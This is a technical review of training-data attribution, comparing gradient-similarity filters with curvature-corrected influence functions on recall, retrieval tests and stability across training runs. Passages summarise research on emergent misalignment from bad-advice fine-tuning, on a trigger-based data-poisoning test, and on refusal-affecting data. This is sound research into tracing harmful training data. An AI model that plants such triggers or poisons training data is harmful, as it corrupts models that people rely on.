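Real influence scores have heavier tails than a normal distribution, which could raise or lower recall. One cause is that some training gradients are much longer than others, and a long gradient raises both the filter score and the influence score. Suppose that 1% of training gradients are ten times as long as the rest, and that the two scores otherwise correlate at 0.3. A long-gradient example whose influence is two standard deviations above the average for long gradients then passes a 10% filter with probability 0.69, more than twice the figure in the table. But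 if the filter keeps only 1% of examples, about 40% of those kept would have long gradients, and they would displace influential examples with gradients of ordinary length.

A single correlation can also hide differences between the two ends of the ranking. The scores might identify nearly the same harmful examples but mostly different helpful ones, and only one of these groups may matter to the user.

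### Recovering training data with a known property

Sindlinger and colleagues compared gradient similarity with two methods that correct for curvature. For each of four grammatical phenomena, they trained one language model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus without the sentences containing it. They then chose test sentences that only the first model handled correctly, and checked whether each method traced this ability to the removed sentences.

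They called their gradient method GradSim. It takes the cosine of compressed gradients and makes no correction for curvature. The other two methods were TrackStar, without its rescaling by the optimiser's statistics, and K-FAC. The table shows the percentage of each method's top ten sentences that contained the phenomenon, for the model trained on 5.6 billion tokens:

| Phenomenon | Queries | GradSim | TrackStar | K-FAC |
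|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexives ("The boy hurt himself") | 354 | 11.9 | 20.1 | 30.3 |
| Negative polarity ("not playing anymore") | 33 | 34.5 | 45.2 | 50.9 |
| Quantifiers after "there are" ("There are few cars") | 69 | 76.7 | 77.8 | 85.5 |
| Question word order ("Which girls ran?") | 191 | 37.1 | 15.4 | 50.4 |

K-FAC did best throughout. GradSim did worst on three of the four phenomena and on a separate test of facts, but TrackStar did much worse than GradSim on question word order, although Sindlinger and colleagues describe GradSim as consistently the weakest method. So a curvature correction does not always help, and its form matters. For quantifiers after "there are", GradSim scored only 1.1 percentage points below TrackStar and 8.8 below K-FAC, so the inner product's disadvantage also depends on the query.

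This test is harder than filtering, so a method that fails it can still work well as a filter. GradSim had to place the right sentences in the top ten out of about five million, whereas a filter that keeps 1% only has to place them in the top 50,000.

A sentence can also be influential without containing the phenomenon. Most of K-FAC's top sentences that lacked it were still linguistically relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "The boy hurt himself". Sindlinger and colleagues count such a sentence as a miss, although it may well have influenced the model.

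In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) trained a model on a mixture of half good and half bad advice. WildGuard, a classifier of harmful text, separated the two almost perfectly, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.9998, compared with 0.917 for EK-FAC influence. Yet removing data by EK-FAC score changed the model's behaviour at least as much as removing it by WildGuard score, so WildGuard was better at detecting bad advice but no better at finding the examples that affected the model's behaviour.

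### Helpful and harmful examples

*Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* compares the two ends of the ranking separately. The study trained a reward model, which predicts which of two texts people prefer, by fine-tuning Llama-3.2-1B on about 8,500 pairs of short summaries, using adapters with about 1.2 million parameters. It averaged each training example's score over 100 validation pairs, then removed the best or worst examples by each ranking and retrained the model.

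Gradient similarity was better than influence at finding the most helpful examples. Removing the top 30% by gradient similarity cut the model's accuracy to 50%, which is chance, while removing the top 30% by influence left it at roughly 56%. For harmful examples, removing by gradient similarity worked about as well as removing at random. Removing the most harmful 10% by influence raised accuracy by 1.5 percentage points. The test set had only 1,000 pairs, so the standard error of each accuracy figure is also about 1.5 points, and the study reports that this gain is not statistically significant. The six-point gap for helpful examples is harder to explain by chance.

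The study also counted how many examples the two rankings shared at the top and bottom. The overlap at the top approximates a gradient filter's recall, and equals it when the filter keeps as many examples as there are in the top set by influence. This overlap was close to chance, so a gradient filter would have kept hardly more of the examples that influence ranked highest than a random filter of the same size.

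But in this experiment, the examples the inner product ranked highest had more effect when the model was retrained than those influence ranked highest. Low recall is a serious fault only if the second stage is more accurate than the filter, and here it seems to have been less accurate for the most helpful examples. The solver may be the reason. The study used conjugate gradient, an iterative method for solving linear equations, and estimated the curvature from a new batch of 20 examples at every step. Wang and colleagues note that conjugate gradient tends to work poorly with this kind of sampling noise. They also point to public comparisons in which influence functions with another iterative solver did worse than plain dot products.

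The two rankings agreed on the harmful examples and disagreed on the helpful ones. The study proposes a different explanation for this, that the loss is relatively flat around helpful examples, so correcting for curvature changes little there, and steeper around harmful ones. But that would produce the opposite pattern. The observed pattern may also not appear elsewhere, because the study used a single small dataset and removed most of the original text to save compute.

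### When the two scores perform alike

Paulo and colleagues provide the best evidence for gradient similarity. They studied emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on narrowly harmful data behaves badly in unrelated contexts. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, and repeated this with bad advice on cars and on education. They then scored every example with EK-FAC influence and with the cosine similarity of compressed gradients at the final checkpoint, removed the top or bottom 20%, and retrained the model 12 times with different seeds and data orders.

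For career advice, about 45% of the fine-tuned model's answers to the test questions were misaligned. Removing the most influential 20% of examples lowered this to about 40%, and removing the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%. Removing a random 20% barely changed it. Across the three datasets, EK-FAC separated the examples slightly better than the gradient cosine. The researchers considered the two methods close enough to use only the much faster cosine on ten other models.

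Another paper by some of the same researchers, *Mitigating Emergent Misalignment with Data Attribution* (Jaburi, Paulo and colleagues, 2025), seems to have found a similar result. Sindlinger and colleagues cite it as showing that the identity matrix and EK-FAC often match in fine-tuning.

The choice of query probably helped the cosine agree with influence in the 2026 experiments. Paulo and colleagues built the query gradient from ten sampled answers to each question rather than one. They scored each answer for misalignment and subtracted the question's average score, so that better and worse answers counted with opposite signs. They did this to cancel features that all the answers shared, such as being in English. In the example above, this corresponds to moving the query gradient from $(1, 1)$ towards $(0.1, 1)$, where the inner product and influence agree much better. Someone using a gradient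 filter could also cancel shared features by subtracting the gradient of a similar but correct answer from that of the answer under study.

This cannot be the whole explanation, because Sindlinger and colleagues also used a contrast, between a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence, and K-FAC still did better than GradSim. The two experiments differ in several other ways. One traced a broad behaviour to a few thousand similar examples through small adapters, and the other traced single sentences to a large and varied corpus through a whole network. Retraining tests also measure the combined effect of a group of examples, so similar results do not imply high recall.

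### How much better curvature helps

Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) tested in *Better Hessians Matter* whether a more accurate curvature matrix gives more accurate influence scores. They trained small networks on 1,617 images of handwritten digits, each 8 by 8 pixels, so that they could compute the exact Hessian. They compared it with four approximations: the Gauss–Newton matrix, a version of that matrix that treats each layer separately, EK-FAC and K-FAC. For each setting, they checked the scores against about 5,000 retrained models.

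Accuracy generally fell in that order, from the exact Hessian to K-FAC. The methods differed more in deeper networks, and less after 1,000 passes over the data than after 10. A small error in the matrix could greatly reduce accuracy. After 10 passes, replacing the exact Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix accounted for less than 4% of the total approximation error but about 72% of the total loss in accuracy.

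None of the five matrices was the identity, so these results bear only indirectly on the inner product. If the trend continued, the inner product would do worse than K-FAC. Large language models are deep, and their training usually stops well before the loss reaches a minimum. Both conditions widened the gaps in this experiment, but results from networks this small are weak evidence about language models. The GPT-2 results in *LoRIF* are more relevant. There, the plain inner product did far worse than a score that combined the same gradients with curvature.

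None of the studies discussed so far directly measures the recall of an inner-product filter. Guo et al. and Anders et al. measured recall only for other filters. The available evidence suggests that recall could be high for a contrastive query in fine-tuning and low for a single output of a pretrained model, but does not give a number for either case.

### Estimating recall by sampling the discarded examples

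Anyone who uses the filter can estimate its recall on their own data:

1. Run the filter and compute the full influence score for every example in the retained set.
2. Choose a score above which an example counts as influential, and count the retained examples above it. Call this number $R$.
3. Draw $s$ examples at random from the $d$ discarded ones, and compute their full scores too.
4. If $x$ of these are above the threshold, estimate the number of influential examples that the filter missed as $\hat{M} = xd/s$, and the recall as $R/(R+\hat{M})$.

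Suppose the filter keeps 5% of 100,000 training examples and discards the other 95,000. Sixty of the retained examples are above the threshold, and a random sample of 5,000 discarded examples contains two more. The estimated number of misses is $2\times 95{,}000/5{,}000 = 38$, and the estimated recall is $60/98$, or 61%. These estimates are very uncertain because the sample contained only two misses. A 95% confidence interval for the number of misses runs from about 5 to 137, so the recall could be anywhere from 30% to 93%.

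Finding no influential examples in a sample of 1,000 discarded ones is weak evidence that the filter has high recall. If 280 of the 95,000 discarded examples were influential, a sample of that size would still contain none of them about 5% of the time. With 60 influential examples in the retained set, a recall as low as 18% is therefore compatible with the result. A sample of 10,000 with no influential examples is much more informative, since it rules out more than about 27 misses at the same confidence level, which puts recall at 69% or higher.

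If the filter missed $M$ influential examples, the chance that the sample contains none of them is about $(1-s/d)^M$. Setting this to 5% gives the sample needed for a 95% chance of catching at least one:

| Influential examples among the 95,000 discarded | Sample needed | Share of discarded examples |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 570 | 0.6% |
| 100 | 2,800 | 3% |
| 50 | 5,500 | 6% |
| 10 | 24,600 | 26% |
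| 1 | 90,250 | 95% |

To catch one of 50 misses by sampling, the user has to score more examples than the filter kept, which more than doubles the work of the second stage. For finding a single decisive document, sampling is hardly better than scoring everything.

Sampling is more practical with many queries, because one training gradient can serve all of them. Suppose someone draws 5,500 examples from the whole training set, scores them for 100 queries, and counts for each query only the examples that the filter discarded for that query. If the filter misses 50 influential examples per query, the sample will contain about 275 misses in total. That is enough to estimate average recall well, but not the recall for any one query. For a small training set, it may be simpler to score every example for a few dozen trial queries in one pass, which gives the exact recall at every keep fraction for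 those queries.

Another way to find more misses with the same work is to draw more of the sample from just below the cut-off, where misses are most likely. In the normal model with a correlation of 0.5, a filter that keeps 5% of examples misses 64% of those whose influence equals the average of the top 1%. More than half of these misses rank between the top 5% and the top 20% by inner product, a band that contains only 16% of the discarded examples. The user then has to divide the count from each part of the ranking by that part's sampling rate to estimate the total number of misses. Some of the sample still has to come from further down, because an influential example whose inner product has the wrong sign can rank anywhere, even at the bottom.

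## Whether the same examples are kept when training is repeated

A filter's recall applies to one trained model. If a developer trains again on the same data, the final parameters will differ, which changes the gradients, so the filter may keep different examples. This matters most to people who delete or relabel the examples they find, because they will then train a new model.

### What can change the retained set

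Random initialisation, data order and batch size all change the trained parameters, and therefore every gradient. Using a different checkpoint from the same run also changes the parameters. Random projection adds noise to the scores without changing the parameters, and a user can keep that noise fixed by reusing the projection matrix.

The choice of queries also affects which examples rank highest. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) scored 200 fine-tuning examples by their effect on when Llama-3.2-3B refuses a request. They scored the examples twice without retraining the model, using two overlapping sets of harmful prompts. The two top-50 lists shared about 40 examples, compared with the 12 or 13 expected by chance.

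The keep fraction does not affect the ranking. With a fixed ranking, raising the fraction from 5% to 10% only adds examples. Two retained sets of the same size can therefore differ only if the scores have changed.

Small changes in the scores mainly affect examples near the cut-off. Suppose the scores from two runs are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.95, and the filter keeps the top 10%. An example that barely passes the filter in the first run has a 42% chance of passing in the second, while an example in the middle of the top 1% is almost certain to pass again. If the correlation is only 0.6, these chances fall to 26% and 63%, so even the highest-ranked examples often drop out.

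### Overlap between pairs of runs

The most direct measurement comes from Karthikeyan and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*. They trained small convolutional networks to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s, using 1,000 training images from MNIST, and handwritten As from Bs, using about 800 from CoMNIST. They varied the initialisation, data order and batch size one at a time, with four settings of each. For each of 200 test images, they compared the top tenth of the training set between every pair of runs.

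This is the overlap between the sets retained by a filter with a keep fraction of 10%, so the first row below directly measures how much a gradient filter's retained sets overlap. All figures are percentages, and the overlap expected by chance is 10%.

| Score | MNIST: initialisation | MNIST: order | MNIST: batch size | CoMNIST: initialisation | CoMNIST: order | CoMNIST: batch size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
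| Gradient inner product | 59 | 82 | 76 | 63 | 75 | 71 |
| Gradient cosine | 55 | 71 | 72 | 35 | 50 | 43 |
| TracIn over checkpoints | 56 | 79 | 75 | 63 | 70 | 68 |
| Influence functions | 26 | 33 | 30 | 27 | 32 | 29 |
| Leave-one-out retraining | 19 | 17 | 27 | 12 | 10 | 13 |

The gradient inner product was much steadier than influence functions or leave-one-out retraining, but it still replaced about 40 of its 100 MNIST images when the initialisation changed. Some papers report the Jaccard index instead, which divides the number of shared examples by the number that appear in either set. For an overlap $o$ between sets of equal size, it equals

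$$J = \frac{o}{2-o}.$$

If two sets of 100 images overlap by 59%, their Jaccard index is 0.42, because they share 59 of 141 distinct images. The two numbers are easy to confuse, and the Jaccard index is lower unless the sets are identical or share no images.

Chance may also be too weak a baseline here. With only two classes, picking examples at random from the query's class would already give an overlap of about 20%.

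On CoMNIST, cosine scores from two initialisations had a correlation of 0.96, but the top 10% of training images from each overlapped by only 35%. This is probably because many training images of the query's class have nearly the same cosine with the query, so tiny changes in the scores reorder the top of the list.

Influence functions had the opposite pattern, with correlations close to zero but overlaps of 26% to 33%. This could happen if the same unusual images had extreme scores in every run but the signs of those scores changed between runs. Ranking by absolute value would then be more stable, though Karthikeyan and Søgaard did not test this. They computed the Hessian's inverse exactly, so an inaccurate solver cannot explain the instability. Small changes to the damping constant altered the scores a lot. This suggests that the instability comes at least partly from directions in which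 the loss is nearly flat, because dividing by a small curvature magnifies any noise.

The percentages may not carry over to a large language model, because these networks were tiny and learned an easy task from random initial parameters.

### Stable scores can be wrong

As the table of ten made-up examples showed, two runs can agree closely and still both miss an influential example. Karthikeyan and Søgaard tested accuracy separately by poisoning the training data. They added a small trigger to 100 training images of one class and gave them the label of the other, so that the network learned to misclassify any image with the trigger. A good method should give the poisoned images high scores when the query is a test image with the trigger. On MNIST, every method they tested did so once they averaged its scores over 20 models. On CoMNIST, TracIn succeeded, but the gradient inner product, influence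 functions and representer point selection failed. Representer point selection, which compares final-layer features, had the highest overlap in five of the six comparisons between runs, while influence functions were far less stable.

The paper's introduction lists the cosine among the failures on CoMNIST, but its results section lists it among the successes. If the results section is right, the cosine may have succeeded because the trained network already fitted the poisoned images well. Their final gradients would then be small, which lowers an inner product but not a cosine.

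### An unstable target limits measured recall

The influence ranking used to measure recall can change between training runs. A gradient filter computed on the same model as the influence scores may reflect some of the same run-specific effects. A filter that does not depend on the current run, such as word matching or a set of examples retained from an earlier run, can predict only the parts of the ranking that different runs have in common.

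Suppose influence scores from two runs have a correlation of 0.6, again with normal distributions. The best such filter would rank examples exactly by their average influence over infinitely many runs. With a keep fraction of 10%, it would still find only 54% of the top tenth in any one run. If a filter had a measured recall of 50%, nearly all of the shortfall would come from the target changing between runs, although it might be mistaken for a fault in the filter.

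Results of retraining are noisy in the same way. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, retrained models on random subsets of their data and separated the effect of the subset from the effect of the random seed. Let $\nu$ be the variance due to the seed divided by the variance due to the subset, and let $R$ be the number of retrainings averaged for each subset. A method whose predictions have a correlation of $\rho$ with the noise-free results then has a measured correlation of

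$$\rho_R = \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1+\nu/R}}.$$

Setting $\rho$ to 1 gives the highest correlation that even a perfect method could reach:

| Model and data | Noise ratio $\nu$ | Ceiling, one retraining | Ceiling, five retrainings |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| BERT, QNLI | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 |

The two language models have much higher ceilings than the image classifier. Vary and colleagues also show how to correct for the noise instead of averaging it out. By retraining twice per subset, they could estimate $\nu$ and reproduce the usual five-seed score with two to five times fewer retrainings.

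Removing one example changes a model far less than training on a random subset does, so leave-one-out results are even noisier. Suppose removing an example raises the query's loss by 0.01 on average, and the loss varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1. It would then take 800 runs with the example and 800 without it for the difference to be twice its standard error. Using the same seeds for both sets of runs can reduce this number. *LoRIF* did this with GPT-2 and still trained 2,550 models to measure the effects of removing 50 examples.

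### Redefining influence

One response is to choose a target that does not involve retraining from scratch. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* proposes the proximal Bregman response function, the local adjustment of the trained model that influence functions describe. In the paper's experiments, most of the gap between influence functions and leave-one-out retraining came from this difference in target, and much less came from approximation errors such as treating the response as linear.

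For five types of network trained on handwritten digits, the paper compared influence scores with the measured effects of removing 20 random images. The scores' rank correlations with the effects measured by retraining from scratch ranged from −0.08 to 0.12, while those with the new target ranged from 0.52 to 0.99. Klochkov and Liu checked their influence calculations against the new target partly because it avoids the randomness of retraining.

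This makes higher accuracy possible for one trained model, but it does not make two runs agree, because the new target depends on the trained parameters, which differ between runs. The overlaps that Karthikeyan and Søgaard measured could be just as low even if the influence scores in both runs were exact.

Whether differences between runs in which examples are kept are a problem depends on what the user wants to know. Someone asking why a deployed model gave a particular answer needs the examples that shaped that model, even if another run would have learned the answer from other data. But someone cleaning a dataset for future models needs examples that matter in most runs.

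Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, give a definition suited to the second purpose. They treat each training run as a random draw from a distribution of possible models, and define an example's influence as the change in that distribution when the example is removed. On this view, influence functions match leave-one-out retraining poorly mostly because of noise. The effect of one example is small compared with the variation between runs, so a single retraining gives very little information about it.

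In a small regression problem, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that removing one point shifted the average prediction the most, while removing another shifted it only modestly but made the predictions far more uncertain. Which point counts as more influential depends on whether one compares averages or whole distributions of predictions.

Panda and colleagues give a similar example with two harmful data points. Removing the first always raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, and removing the second raises it by 1 point in one run out of ten. The average gain is the same, but a developer who trains only once should remove the first, while one who trains many models and keeps the best should remove the second.

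Their method, f-INE, scores an example by how easily one could tell runs with it from runs without it. If a test for telling them apart has a false-positive rate $\alpha$ and a false-negative rate $\beta$, the score is

$$\mu = \Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha) - \Phi^{-1}(\beta).$$

A score of 0 means the test does no better than guessing. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the test would detect the example's presence 26% of the time with a score of 1 and 91% of the time with a score of 3. Measuring the score directly would take hundreds of retrainings, so f-INE estimates it from gradients at many points in a single run.

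### Measurements on language models and other large networks

No published study seems to have retrained a language model and measured how much the top of a query's gradient inner-product ranking changes. The available results are for related scores.

Bejan, Sokolov and Filippova (2023), in *Make Every Example Count*, measured the stability of self-influence, which is an example's influence on its own loss. They trained each model twice, changing the seed, data order and batch size together, and compared the tenth of examples with the highest self-influence in each run. The overlap was 78% to 88% for LongT5, a language model fine-tuned to answer questions, depending on the method and layers used. It was 41% to 65% for a translation model trained from scratch on very noisy web text.

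These figures are much higher than those for influence functions on handwritten characters, but self-influence is easier to reproduce. It depends mostly on how unusual an example is, and its sign cannot flip as long as the curvature is positive. The two LongT5 runs also started from pretrained weights, which probably made them more alike.

Two of the results offer hints for a gradient filter. On the translation data, TracIn's overlap was 14 to 23 percentage points higher than that of an influence function using the same layers. Gradients from the last layers also gave steadier rankings than those from the first layers, which is another reason to favour the fast output-layer filters. However, this advantage disappeared when Bejan and colleagues compared models of different capacity.

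Panda and colleagues also compared how much the scores of f-INE and the gradient-cosine method LESS varied when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B with three seeds. For each training example, they divided the standard deviation of its three scores by the absolute value of their mean. Averaged over the whole training set, this ratio was 64% lower for f-INE. This is limited evidence against gradient cosines, because the ratio becomes very large whenever the mean is close to zero, as it probably is for most LESS scores. f-INE tries many thresholds and reports the score of largest magnitude, so its scores are less likely to be near zero. The ratio also does not measure how many examples would enter or leave a retained set.

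*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) tested whether gradients could identify which of a language model's own answers taught it a behaviour during reinforcement learning. When the paper controlled for how fluent the answers were, the results differed across three seeds with identical settings. Gradient length beat chance on the first seed, gradient direction did on the second, and both did on the third.

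Results varied even for a single trained model. For the second model, gradient direction gave an area under the ROC curve of 0.624 on one set of answers but 0.526, indistinguishable from guessing, on a fresh set. The strength of the behaviour also differed across the three seeds (1.0, 0.4 and 0.7 on 20 test prompts), so some of the instability probably reflects real differences in what the models had learned.

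More encouragingly, *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), which traces individual components of language models to training data, reports highly consistent rankings across random seeds. It describes this as robustness to incidental randomness in the pipeline. Varying that randomness is a weaker test than retraining the model.

*From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) studied networks that learn from synthetic tables to make predictions about new ones. Across seeds and checkpoints, influence functions had a stability score of 0.85, TracIn 0.80 and similarity between internal representations 0.70. Influence functions were thus more stable than TracIn, a gradient score. The result on handwritten characters was the opposite, so the inner product's stability advantage there may not generalize.

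The same paper also summed the scores of all training tasks produced by the same generating process, which raised the stability of influence to 0.91 and of TracIn to 0.84. Near-duplicates can swap ranks between runs, but their combined score changes less. If a training set contains many near-duplicates, low overlap between retained sets may therefore do little harm, because each set contains some copy of the same content.

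### Averaging over several runs

When the goal is to find examples that matter in most runs, the obvious remedy is to train several models, compute each example's score on each of them, and rank by the average. Suppose a score consists of a steady part and noise that is independent from run to run. Averaging over $K$ runs divides the variance of the noise by $K$. If single-run scores have a correlation of $r$, two separate averages of $K$ runs have a correlation of

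$$r_K = \frac{K r}{1+(K-1)\,r}.$$

If scores from two single runs have a correlation of $r = 0.6$, scores averaged over five runs each have a correlation of $3/3.4$, or about 0.88. If the scores are normally distributed and the filter keeps 10% of examples, the expected overlap between the two kept sets rises from 39% to 66%.

Karthikeyan and Søgaard tested this with two separate sets of 20 models:

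| Score | MNIST, single runs | MNIST, averages of 20 | CoMNIST, single runs | CoMNIST, averages of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient inner product | 58% | 87% | 65% | 78% |
| Gradient cosine | 62% | 89% | 35% | 62% |
| Influence functions | 29% | 29% | 25% | 27% |

Averaging over training runs made both gradient scores much more stable. It hardly changed the stability of influence functions, because their scores from single runs were almost uncorrelated. In this setting, even with a more stable filter, the influence scores computed for the kept examples would still be unstable.

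The inner product also improved less than the formula predicts. On CoMNIST, averaging 20 runs should have raised its single-run correlation from 0.53 to 0.96, but raised it only to 0.87, possibly because a run with unusually long gradients can dominate the average. Converting each run's scores to ranks before averaging would give every run the same weight.

Averaging over checkpoints from a single run is not a substitute for averaging over separate runs. Checkpoints from one run share the same initialisation and data order, so their noise is not independent. TracIn averages over such checkpoints, and in the first table its overlap was never higher than that of the inner product at the final model.

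### Keeping more examples instead

A larger keep fraction is another way to protect examples that noise might push below the cut-off. To compare the options, suppose the aim is to keep the top tenth of the training set by the filter's own score, averaged over infinitely many runs. With normal distributions and a correlation of 0.6 between runs, the results would be:

| Method | Share of training set kept | Share of the steady top tenth found |
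|---|---|---|
| One run, top 10% | 10% | 54% |
| One run, top 20% | 20% | 77% |
| One run, top 27% | 27% | 85% |
| Average of five runs, top 10% | 10% | 76% |
| Everything in the top 10% of any of five runs | 27% | 95% |
| Average of five runs, top 27% | 27% | 99% |

Doubling the keep fraction thus recovers as much as averaging five runs, and it usually takes far less computation. If one unit of computation is one gradient for every training example, training a model for three epochs takes about 3 units. Averaging five runs takes 12 units to train four extra models and 5 to compute the filter's gradients on all five, for a total of 17, compared with 1 for filtering with the original model alone. Keeping an extra 10% of the examples adds $0.1E$ units, where $E$ is the number of gradients that the second stage needs per example. Averaging therefore takes less computation only if $E$ is above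 about 160, as it is when the second stage retrains the model. For a pretrained language model, training four more copies is rarely possible.

Combining the retained sets of five runs needs the same extra models as averaging and finds slightly fewer of the steady examples for the same number kept. However, it keeps an example that scores very highly in one run and poorly in the other four, which averaging could miss. It is therefore safer for rare but large effects, like the second data point in Panda and colleagues' example.

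All these figures measure how well a method finds the part of the filter's score that stays the same across runs. Averaging cannot correct a score that differs from influence in every run. Even if only noise changes, accuracy improves more slowly than stability. When averaging five runs raises the correlation between averages from 0.6 to 0.88, the correlation with any fixed target rises by a factor of only $\sqrt{0.88/0.6}$, or about 1.2.

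After two training runs, a developer can estimate how much averaging over more runs would help by using the correlation between the two runs' scores as $r$ in the formula. Vary and colleagues used a similar calculation to predict how well averaged attribution scores would match retraining. Two sets of scores were usually enough to predict the accuracy of larger averages to within 0.008, although one particularly noisy method needed five.
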